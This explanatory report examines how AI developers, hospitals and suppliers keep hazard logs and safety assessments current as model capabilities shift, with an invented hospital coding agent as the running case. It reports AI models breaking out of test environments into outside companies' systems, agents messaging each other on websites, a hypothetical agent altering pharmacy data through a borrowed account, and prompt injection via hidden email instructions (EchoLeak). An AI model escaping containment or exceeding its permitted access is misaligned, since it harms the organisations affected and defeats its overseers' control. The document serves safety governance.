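Fable 5.1, released in September, has looser cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says users can now use it to find software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do in June, when that counted as bypassing the safeguards.

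The risk from a model can also rise without any change to the model, because people start using it differently. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier. A model's tendency to agree too readily does little harm when a user asks about grammar, but it is more dangerous when the user is in distress.

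### Incidents that came to light later

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic had intentionally run the models without their cybersecurity safeguards, but a misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet.

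According to its report, which Willison quotes, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six were involved in the incidents, the earliest run dating from April. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Reading every transcript at five minutes each would have taken one person about 11,750 hours, so Anthropic used AI agents for the search.

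That search missed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The agents had overlooked a set of transcripts that also came from tests with internet access, and the incident was among them. Anthropic has since widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had also left messages for each other on ten other websites, which OpenAI described as less serious activity resembling spam.

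These incidents show that a developer's files can contain evidence about a model's behavior that nobody has read. None of them shows that a model became more capable after release. The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. For about six months, a customer who asked whether the model had ever broken into a real system during testing could have received an honest but wrong answer.

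## Do AI developers keep anything that works like a hazard log?

The companies that train the most capable AI models publish long documents about what could go wrong with them. These documents serve some of the purposes of a hazard log, but the companies organise them around models, capability levels or arguments, so a reader usually can't look up one hazard and find its owner, its measures and the reason someone closed it. A company may also keep a private list of hazards that outsiders can't inspect.

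METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, written when Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2, counts twelve developers with published safety policies. The documents closest to a hazard log are the Model Report under the EU's code of practice, Anthropic's Risk Reports, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The NHS requires suppliers of clinical software to keep an actual hazard log, even when the software contains a language model.

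### What the records contain

Developers can follow the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. The code's safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In *AI Act Documents*, the code's drafters said they assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

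Before putting such a model on the market, a developer writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The developer identifies the systemic risks, develops scenarios for each, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The report also describes the versions on offer, the test results, and how testers drew out the model's abilities, and it includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

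An engineer would recognise much of this, since the scenarios resemble accident sequences and the description of versions gives part of the configuration. Developers should also consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee them, the software others may build the model into and the computing resources available when it runs. But H-07, the hospital's entry about a coding agent that alters pharmacy data, is far too local to count as a systemic risk, so the supplier's Model Report would not cover it.

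Developers must also keep track of their key decisions about systemic risk so that they can show them to the AI Office. They don't have to keep this information "in one medium or place", and may compile it when the Office asks. A file compiled on request can be complete, but nobody could have used it before then to check which hazards were still open.

Anthropic divides catastrophic risk into threat models, which are specific ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each Risk Report describes the evidence about the models' capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the remaining risk for each threat model. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the part on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) consists largely of numbered claims. Claim 3, for example, is that unknown severe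 and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and it has four numbered subclaims.

A reader can cite claim 3.2 of the Risk Report much as an engineer cites entry H-07 in a hazard log. But the claims form an argument that the overall risk is low, which makes the report more like a safety case. If a safeguard fails, a reader has to work out which claims depended on it, whereas a hazard log should already record what depends on each safeguard.

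OpenAI and Google DeepMind organise their frameworks around capability levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds called High and Critical, and OpenAI (2026) described it in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under EU and Californian law. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards.

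A capability level, such as "the model can find and exploit software flaws", describes only the model, while a hazard also involves the people using it, its tools and its safeguards. One capability can contribute to many hazards, and some hazards need no unusual capability. For example, the hospital's agent could change a dose limit with a simple database command.

### What triggers a new assessment

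The EU code requires a developer to update its Model Report when the developer has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk. The code gives five examples of such grounds. The cases in the right-hand column are invented.

| Ground | Case |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer named in advance has come about | The developer's argument relied on a safeguard that users have now learned to bypass |
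| The model's capabilities, tendencies or access have changed materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computation | The developer lets the model work on each task for 20 times as long |
| People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways | Power companies connect a chat model to their control rooms |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one | Another company's model breaks out of a test environment |
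| New findings undermine the earlier tests, improve the methods of testing, or suggest that the assessment is materially wrong | Researchers publish a scaffold that doubles the model's test scores |

These grounds fit AI models well. The second includes changes that don't alter the weights, and under the fourth, an incident at one company can be grounds for reopening another's assessment. The weakest part is the word "materially", because the rule gives no numerical threshold. A developer can't tell from it whether, for example, the sixfold rise in time horizon that AISI got from a larger token budget is material.

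A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment and update the report before offering the changed model to customers. Other updates are due "within a reasonable amount of time" after the developer learns of the grounds for them. The AI Office must receive each update within five business days after it is confirmed. Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a certain time or when users get access to more computation.

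Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. There are exceptions if a more capable model is due within a month, if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an established reference model, or if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access have not changed. A developer can't know that capabilities are unchanged, as the last exception requires, unless it has tested the model with current scaffolds.

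Anthropic reports on risk mainly on a schedule, and has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all the models it had publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

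Neither of the two extra triggers clearly covers a released model that improves because someone outside Anthropic writes a better scaffold. The next scheduled report, up to six months later, would cover the improvement. Anthropic could publish an analysis sooner, but its policy doesn't require it to.

Shorter intervals can also make assessments less thorough. Anthropic (2026) recounts in its policy history that the company once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were improving their elicitation. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Frequent assessments with poor elicitation may miss a dangerous capability several times in a row, but longer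 intervals leave an outdated conclusion in place for longer.

An early draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for evaluations at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to the forum summary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. That rule covers improvements made after training only if OpenAI counts them toward effective compute. Toolformer's gain from using tools, for example, was equivalent to more than four doublings of training compute. Version 2, from April 2025, also covered significant changes in how people could use an existing model, such as permission to fine-tune it, if those changes made the earlier reports inapplicable.

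OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's new safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Evidence from tests and incidents therefore led OpenAI to change the rules as well as the verdict.

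According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model now needs "a safety review to advance to the next stage". The stages are research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to customers. This is a sensible trigger before release, but a released model has no later stage to enter, so OpenAI then has to rely on monitoring models in use and judging whether a change is important enough to review.

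Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, set a goal of evaluating models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The three-month interval is unusual because it treats improvement after training as accumulating over time. The company published version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, and its *Frontier Safety* page describes protocols to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle". A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes some of the changes but finds the new governance section thin and says the company still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

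### Saying in advance when the argument will fail

The EU code requires the developer to state in the Model Report the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If one of those conditions comes about, the developer has grounds to update the report. Many hazard logs could borrow this requirement.

These conditions resemble the assumptions in H-07, but they are much more useful when someone can test whether they have been met. A good example is "Someone gets the model to finish AISI's simulated company attack with fewer than 30 million tokens." AISI found that no model had done this, and an engineer could rerun the test every month with the newest scaffolds. "The model becomes much more capable" is nearly useless, because people can argue for months about whether it has happened.

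Under the code, developers give an executive responsibility for the risks from their models, and that executive delegates parts of the work to managers of particular research areas or products. Another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors the process. The code doesn't make a named person responsible for watching each condition, whereas each assumption in the hospital's log has its own member of staff, who can be asked on a given day whether it is still true.

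Developers must also leave a safety margin for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", for weak elicitation and for safeguards that fail. Suppose a developer considers a time horizon of eight hours on cyberattacks too dangerous, and measures a model's horizon at two hours. The margin is two doublings, or a little over nine months at a doubling time of 4.7 months. But the larger token budget in AISI's tests raised the horizon of the most capable models about sevenfold, or 2.8 doublings. If the developer tested with the smaller budget, the model would already exceed the eight-hour limit for anyone who pays for the larger one.

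### Verdicts that changed

In February 2026 Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings very low. In August it raised the rating to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This is close to reopening a hazard log entry, because the company reassessed a risk it had already accepted, found it to be higher, and published both ratings with dates.

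Anthropic was also less sure of its assessment of Model 2, an internal model it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer captured increases in capability. In the Ministry of Defence's terms, those tests could no longer detect counter-evidence, so a steady score can't support a claim that the model's capabilities have changed little.

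The August report also revealed a fault in a safeguard. Anthropic runs classifiers that should stop its models from helping someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that they did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The February Risk Report appeared while that gap was open. A hazard log entry that marked the classifiers "in place" could have been right for the public products and wrong for the contractors. The entry needs to name the groups of users for whom someone has checked the measure.

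Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to describe noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous one. The company must also say whether its decisions since then to use new models internally still look reasonable. These updates serve part of a journal's purpose, but a summary every few months is less useful to an investigator than a dated record of each change.

Anthropic approves its own Risk Reports, whereas a contractor at Crossrail could not close its own hazard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve the report and then send it to the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outside review is required only in some cases, mainly when a report covers models that can automate AI research and Anthropic has withheld important information from the public version.

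METR did review part of the February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and imprecise questions. METR also pointed out that the report's claims covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. A reader who missed that limit could have wrongly applied the report's conclusion to Mythos Preview.

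*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the Anthropic record that looks most like a hazard log, is an archive of goals that the company has completed or changed. Each entry gives the goal's title, status, target date and original wording. One goal was for Anthropic's own method of finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards to match everything that participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, could find. Anthropic set the goal on 19 February 2026, completed it on 6 October and removed it from the current list on 19 October.

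Anthropic ran bounties from 20 April to 11 September. If next year's participants have better tools, they may find weaknesses that Anthropic's method misses. The goal would still be completed, which is reasonable, but a closed hazard would need to be reopened.

### Safety cases that software can check

Engineers who maintain a safety case by hand can easily fall behind when the system changes every month. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Carmen Cârlan and several colleagues, proposes a partly automatic approach. Their Dynamic Safety Case Management System combines two techniques from work on self-driving cars.

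The first is a checkable safety argument. Engineers write rules that link its claims to the records they depend on, such as the model version, the list of tools and the test results. Software then flags any claim that no longer matches the records. The second is a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that engineers attach to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, recommends these indicators.

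Suppose a developer claims that nobody with $100 to spend could use its model to take over a company's network. Its evidence is a set of failed attempts with 30 million tokens each. Tokens cost $5 per million, so $100 buys 20 million, which is within the tested range. The indicator is the number of tokens that $100 can buy, and the threshold is 30 million. If the price falls to $2 per million, $100 buys 50 million tokens, and the software flags the claim. The model, scaffold and test results have not changed, so a person looking for changes to the product might have missed the problem.

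Someone still has to decide what to do about a flagged claim. The developer could repeat the attempts with 50 million tokens, restrict access, or give up the claim. If nobody had written a rule about prices, the claim would have stayed in place. Cârlan and colleagues emphasise that the original argument has to be right, especially for the most severe risks.

The demonstration applied the system to an existing template for arguing that a model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks. This shows how the parts fit together, but not how many false alarms the system would raise at a real company or how often engineers would learn to ignore them.

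Progress since then has mostly been on safety cases themselves. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still call the debate about using them for frontier AI nascent. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documents "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that AI models are hard to document as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability. Its first guidelines covered technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigations. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

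The word "continuing" matters because a developer that documents a training run only at the start is describing a model that doesn't exist yet. If the developer has to renew the document to continue the run, it can compare what the model has learned so far with what the developer expected, while stopping would still waste fairly little.

### Hazard logs in the NHS

In England, two NHS Digital standards from 2018 already require hazard logs for clinical software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the hospital or practice that uses the product. Each organisation must keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case report and appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management. The manufacturer must also apply the same process to later modifications and review safety concerns and incidents that users report.

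These rules cover health software in general, including products that use language models. One common product is the clinical note-taker, or ambient scribe, which records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the note. NHS England's April 2025 guidance on these products tells organisations that adopt them to follow DCB0160 and to make sure their suppliers follow DCB0129.

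The two organisations keep separate logs for the same product because they control different things. In the invented entries below, both logs deal with a patient who tells the doctor about a penicillin allergy.

| Field | Supplier's log | Practice's log |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The draft note leaves out or reverses a drug allergy | The doctor signs a note with a missing or reversed allergy |
| Causes | The speech software misses the word "not"; the model leaves the allergy out of its summary | Short appointments; doctors rarely find errors and stop looking for them |
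| Possible accident | A doctor prescribes penicillin and the patient has a severe reaction | The same |
| Measures | The screen shows allergies separately, with a link to the recording | The doctor confirms allergies with the patient before prescribing |
| Evidence | Clinicians compare 2,000 notes with the recordings | Staff check 50 signed notes each month |
| Reasons to reopen | A new model or new instructions; errors that customers report | A new version of the product; more errors in signed notes |

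The supplier can't tell from its 2,000 notes whether a tired doctor reads the draft. The practice can tell from its 50 notes a month, but 50 is too few to detect a rare fault in the model. Both logs describe the same accident, so each organisation needs to know when the other loses one of its safety measures.

Asgari and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this kind of entry in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of clinical notes that language models had written in 18 configurations. About 1.47% of the sentences contained invented information, and the omission rate was 3.45%. If errors fell evenly and independently, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance (1 − 0.9853^30) of containing invented information. Many such errors would be harmless, and the average includes configurations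 that the researchers later improved.

For a hazard log, the changes between configurations matter more than the average. Refining the instructions and the steps in the process reduced major errors to below the rates that earlier studies had found in notes written by people. A later change to the instructions could raise them again. A supplier that recorded only the name of the language model would therefore omit much of what determined the result.

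The NHS standards require suppliers and hospitals to keep hazard logs, and a clinician at each to take responsibility for the work. They don't require either to publish its log, so patients have less to read than they do with Anthropic's Risk Reports.

### Five features compared

Hazard logs in defence and rail have unique entries, a status for each entry, named owners, a journal of changes, and events that require an entry to be reviewed. The table compares the other records on the same features.

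| Record | Unique entries | Status | Owner | Journal | Reopening rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | Systemic risks, with scenarios | Acceptable or not | Executives and managers, by area of the business | Changelog with version numbers and dates | Grounds for doubt, with five examples; every six months for the most capable models |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Threat models and numbered claims | A level of risk, such as "low" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, for the whole report | Review of changes since the last report | Every three to six months; sooner for a significantly more capable model |
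| OpenAI's framework and reviews | Capability thresholds | Reached or not | Safety Advisory Group may review decisions | Dated versions and statements | Review before each new stage |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Critical Capability Levels | Reached or not | The company's internal governance | Dated versions of the framework | Detection throughout the model's life |
| Dynamic safety case | Claims and indicators | Supported or flagged | Depends on the developer | Successive versions of the argument | Automatic flag when a record or measurement changes |
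| NHS hazard log | Hazards | Risk before and after measures | Clinical Safety Officer, for the risk process | Successive versions of the log and the safety case report | Modifications and reported incidents |

The journal column can mislead because a list of framework versions records when a company changed its rules, while a hazard log's journal records when someone changed a verdict. A company could reverse its view of a model three times in a year without changing its framework.

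An example shows how the reopening rules differ. Suppose a developer raises the limit on a released model from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task without changing the weights. The EU code lists more computation as an example of a change that can undermine the justification, so if the developer considers the effect material, it has to reassess the model before offering the higher limit. Anthropic's policy doesn't clearly require a separate analysis, because no new model has come out, and the next Risk Report may be six months away. A dynamic safety case would flag the affected claims the same day if an engineer had linked them to the token limit.

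The supplier of a note-taker used in the NHS would have to put the higher limit through its risk process as a modification. The supplier would probably find little wrong, since a longer budget rarely matters for a short summary, and would record that finding and the new limit in the hazard log.

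## Who keeps the log when the model, the scaffold and the use belong to different parties?

So far, one supplier has provided both the model and the scaffold for the invented hospital. Often, though, a developer trains the model, a software company builds the scaffold, and a deployer, such as the hospital, uses the agent. Each can change something the others rely on. Railway engineers face the same difficulty when one company's trains run on another company's track. They manage it with application conditions, which are conditions a supplier sets on the use of its product and which must be met for the product to be safe.

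### Handing over a condition

The scaffold company might tell its customers to give the agent its own account, with no write access to live data. It can put this condition in a manual, a safety report or a letter. Abbott Risk Consulting recommends that the company not close the condition until the hospital confirms that it understands it and accepts responsibility for it. The company's log should list the condition with an identifier, its source, the party that has to meet it and the related hazard.

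The hospital then treats the condition as a safety requirement (SR-31 in H-07). If the hospital can't meet it, perhaps because the old pharmacy software has only one type of account, it has to work out how much the risk increases and whether the new level is acceptable.

A supplier should first consider whether it could design the condition out. The scaffold company could make the agent refuse to start with an account that can write to live data. This would annoy a few customers with good reasons to use one, but safety would no longer depend on an administrator reading an instruction deep in the manual.

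Some conditions have to pass through an intermediary. Suppose the developer says that a person must approve any command that could affect a patient's treatment, but the scaffold company doesn't know which commands those are. In such cases, Abbott Risk Consulting advises finding someone who can assign the job to the right person and, above all, never letting the responsibility get lost. The scaffold company could build the approval step and ask the hospital to choose who approves. If it forgets to ask, the developer's log will list the condition as accepted even though nobody is meeting it.

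The person who accepts a condition also needs the authority to commit the resources it requires. If an engineer must approve each repair, approvals take 15 minutes, and the agent makes 200 repairs a week, the hospital needs 50 hours of engineers' time every week. A technician who clicks "I accept" during installation can't commit the hospital to that.

### Assumptions on both sides of a boundary

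The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to record what others need to know to connect a product safely, what the contractors assume about neighbouring systems, and what other organisations are entitled to assume about the product. An AI developer could write, for example, "Customers may assume that the weights called version 3.1 will not change" and "Customers may not assume that the model ignores instructions hidden in files." With the second statement, the hospital would have had warning of cause C-14, in which an outsider hides instructions in a fault report.

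When two parties' assumptions conflict, the contractor has to reconcile them, even if this means changing a product still in development. Suppose the scaffold company assumes that the model stops after a command fails, but the developer has trained the newest version to keep trying other ways. Neither company has made a mistake, and neither would find the problem by testing only its own product. The ministry accepts that recording assumptions is fallible, because contractors can't anticipate every use.

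Railways use standards to avoid many of these negotiations. The train builder and the track builder both follow the standard for track gauge, the distance between the rails, so neither has to ask the other about it. But gauge is a single number that anyone can measure, and a requirement like "stays within the assigned repair" is much harder to put into a standard.

### One log or several

The Ministry of Defence wants a single hazard log that everyone with a genuine need can use. The main contractor, the ministry's team or a third party may run it, and responsibility for it can pass from one to another during the project. The contractor usually needs the log most during development, while the ministry's team may be better placed to keep it once the equipment is in service.

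A single shared log works for a warship with one customer. An AI developer with thousands of customers can't share one log with all of them, and a hospital wouldn't want other customers to read about its unrepaired weaknesses. Each party can instead keep a log of what it controls and share only the conditions and assumptions that cross a boundary between parties, using the same identifiers in both logs. The hospital's log has to cover the whole accident sequence, because only the hospital knows that its pharmacists rely on the dose warning.

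A log may still change hands within such a chain. If the scaffold company runs the hospital's log during a three-month trial, at the end the hospital needs the spreadsheet of closed hazards, the evidence behind them, the journal, the unfinished actions, and the names of the people who accepted each condition. Before it takes over, the hospital could choose five closed entries and try to open every file they cite. If the company has deleted the test results for one of them, the hospital should reopen that hazard.

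### Who notices a change first

| Change | Who knows first | Who may not find out | What the others need |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights or instructions under the same name | Developer | Scaffold company and hospital | Notice before release, with a dated list of changes |
| Looser or tighter safeguards | Developer | Hospital | The kinds of request affected |
| New tools or memory in the scaffold | Scaffold company | Hospital, if updates install themselves | Release notes that name any new permissions |
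| Larger computing budget | Whoever sets the limit | The other two | The old and new limits |
| New passwords, data or uses | Hospital | Developer and scaffold company | Notice if the change breaks a condition |
| A better elicitation method | The outsiders who found it | All three | A named person who looks for such methods |
| A near miss on the ward | Hospital | Developer and scaffold company | The exact configuration and a record of the agent's actions |

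A new elicitation method is easy to miss because each of the three organisations can reasonably expect another to be watching for it. The developer probably has the most suitable staff to do this, but the hospital should ask for the name of the person responsible.

### An update without notice

Suppose the hospital has returned to scaffold version 1.8 and closed H-07 again. On 14 October the developer replaces the weights to make the model better at long repairs, but still calls it version 3.1. One reason for closing H-07 still holds, because the agent's account can't write to live data. But the other reason relied on 300 tests of a model that the hospital no longer uses. The staff member responsible for assumption AS-12, that the model stays the same, sees the same version number as before.

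Regular testing would help, but it could take weeks to reveal a fault. If the new weights cause an unwanted change in one repair out of 50, and the hospital repeats 20 test repairs every week, it has a 33% chance of seeing the fault in any one week and about 70% over three weeks. In those three weeks, the agent will have made 600 real repairs and attempted about 12 unwanted changes. The engineers may then spend days checking their own scripts and settings, since the log shows no change to the model.

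Changing a model's instructions on one topic can also affect its responses on others. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how, in May 2025, someone changed the instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make it give a specific answer on one political topic. Grok then began bringing up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

In defence, a contractor that supports equipment in service must get the safety committee's approval before it changes anything. A large AI developer won't ask each customer's permission, but it could keep the old version available for 30 days so customers can test the replacement. For an urgent security fix, which can't wait that long, the developer could give notice on the same day, and the hospital could decide whether to stop the agent while retesting it.

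The Ministry of Defence also makes contractors responsible for ensuring that subcontractors meet its requirements, with audits throughout the supply chain. A small scaffold company is unlikely to be able to audit a large AI developer, so the hospital has another reason to rely mainly on measures it controls, such as account permissions.

### What EU law adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build those models into their own systems. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its data. The developer must supply this without waiting for a request and keep it up to date. The Commission doesn't list a notice period for updates or the results of tests for unsafe behaviour, so a customer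 who wants these should put them in the contract. The information goes to the scaffold company, and the hospital depends on that company to pass it on.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes that it does if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

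For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, the threshold is 10^25. Developers often keep the training figure secret. If the modifier can't estimate it, the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives a substitute threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. In this example the substitute is about 3.3 × 10^24, so a modifier who doesn't know the true figure faces a stricter threshold.

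A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, including any new training data. The hospital would also need the original developer's documents to understand the whole model. If the original model carries systemic risk, the modifier must also meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (GPAI means general-purpose AI).

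Few modifications today are likely to reach the one-third threshold. Fine-tuning takes little computation, and Toolformer showed that even a little fine-tuning can greatly improve a model. A new scaffold needs no training computation. The threshold is a reasonable way to spare small companies paperwork, but it measures how much computation a modifier uses, not how much the model improves.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that any further training by the original developer belongs to the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A hospital that reopened its hazards only when the law recognised a new model would therefore not reopen them after any of the developer's updates.

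The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing the duties on general-purpose models with fines. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### When anyone can download the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run or modify a copy. The developer can't recall those copies, watch how people use them or update them all. Many of the reasons for closing a hazard on the developer's own service therefore don't apply to the copies.

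If a classifier blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, a person with a copy of the weights can run the model without it. If the developer trained the model to refuse, that person can train it further to comply. A licence that forbids attacks is an application condition, but a click on a download page hardly shows that the recipient has understood it and accepted responsibility. People can also pass copies on to others who never saw the page.

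The developer can close hazards that depend only on the published weights. If it removed all patient records from the training data, no copy will reveal them, whoever runs it. A claim that the model can't help with some attack is much harder to support, because it has to cover whatever fine-tuning and scaffolds people may use for years after release. Before release, the developer should at least fine-tune the model for the attack and record the budget it used. If it has to reopen the hazard later, it can warn people and publish a corrected version, but the old one will remain in use.

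How much a correction helps depends on the hazard. Suppose users replace 90% of the copies of a model with a corrected version. If the fault was an occasional wrong drug dose, the risk falls by roughly 90%. If the model would help with cyberattacks, the people who wanted that help probably kept their old copies, so the risk may fall by much less.

Open weights give the hospital a copy of the model that changes only when its own staff change it, so they can repeat the 300 tests on exactly the same model in five years. But the hospital must then look for faults and install corrections itself. It may also have less information, because the EU exempts providers of free and open-source models from the duty to document them for other companies, provided that the weights, architecture and usage information are public and the model doesn't carry systemic risk.

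### Sharing records of incidents

After an incident, the evidence is usually split among the parties. The hospital knows what happened to the patient, the scaffold company may have the agent's commands, and the developer may have the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to list the exact model and system versions, the settings, and each tool, with its version and what it let the agent do. A log administrator could then match the report to a configuration and find the hazards that depend on it.

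They also want developers and deployers to keep fuller records for investigators, including the inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the scaffold, a change log for every version, and a record of how the agent gained access to each tool. In the hospital's September incident, an access record would have shown immediately that the agent was using an engineer's account.

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the weakness after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not establish from public information exactly why the attack worked, and they say investigators would need Copilot's activity logs and the change logs for its defences to judge the fix. Without those logs, a customer could record in its hazard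 log that Microsoft had issued a fix, but would have only Microsoft's word that it was adequate.

Records may also disappear too soon. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. If a pharmacist finds an altered dose limit in a quarterly audit, the developer's record of the repair may already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for agents in riskier settings. These records could contain patient details, so the hospital might keep them itself and ask the developer to keep the version history, which contains no patient details.

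Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people, since knowledge of AI incidents may be spread along the supply chain. In a European survey they cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a public authority. If AI users behave similarly, the scaffold company will hear about many faults that will reach the developer's log only if the company forwards them.

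Near misses are especially useful because they are much more common than accidents, by one estimate up to 300 times as common. If each of 50 hospitals catches one harmful script every four months, no single hospital has much reason to worry. A scaffold company that collects the reports sees 150 a year and can tell all 50 hospitals to reopen their hazard log entries.

Wei and Heim distinguish incidents from issues, which are flaws that could lead to incidents. In a hazard log, an issue would become a new hazard or a new cause of an existing one. An incident or near miss would be recorded against existing hazards, and a closed hazard would be reopened if the event contradicted the reason for closing it.

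Getting companies to report is harder. NASA runs a voluntary reporting scheme for American aviation, which people trust because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. A similar scheme for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where competition discourages developers from sharing information. Until a wider scheme exists, the hospital's contract could require the scaffold company to report other customers' near misses within a week, without naming the customers.

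## What can "closed" mean when capabilities shift?

In November the supplier sends the invented hospital a list of changes, and the hospital learns that the weights of version 3.1 changed on 14 October. It reopens H-07 and has to decide what it can honestly claim when it next closes the entry.

### Which change defeats which ground

Each ground of closure depends on a fact, and different changes make each fact false.

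| Ground | Change that defeats it | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated | An update brings back what someone removed | The hospital uninstalls the agent's email tool, and a new scaffold version installs it again |
| Controlled | New tools or permissions bypass the measure, or someone weakens it | Scaffold 1.9 lends the agent an engineer's account |
| Risk accepted | People use the system more, or for more serious work | The agent goes from 200 repairs a week to 1,000 tasks a day |
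| Not credible | Someone finds a better way to draw out the ability | A larger token budget lets the agent finish a break-in that it never finished in tests |
| Out of scope | A new use moves the system's boundary | A ward starts using the agent on its infusion pump software |
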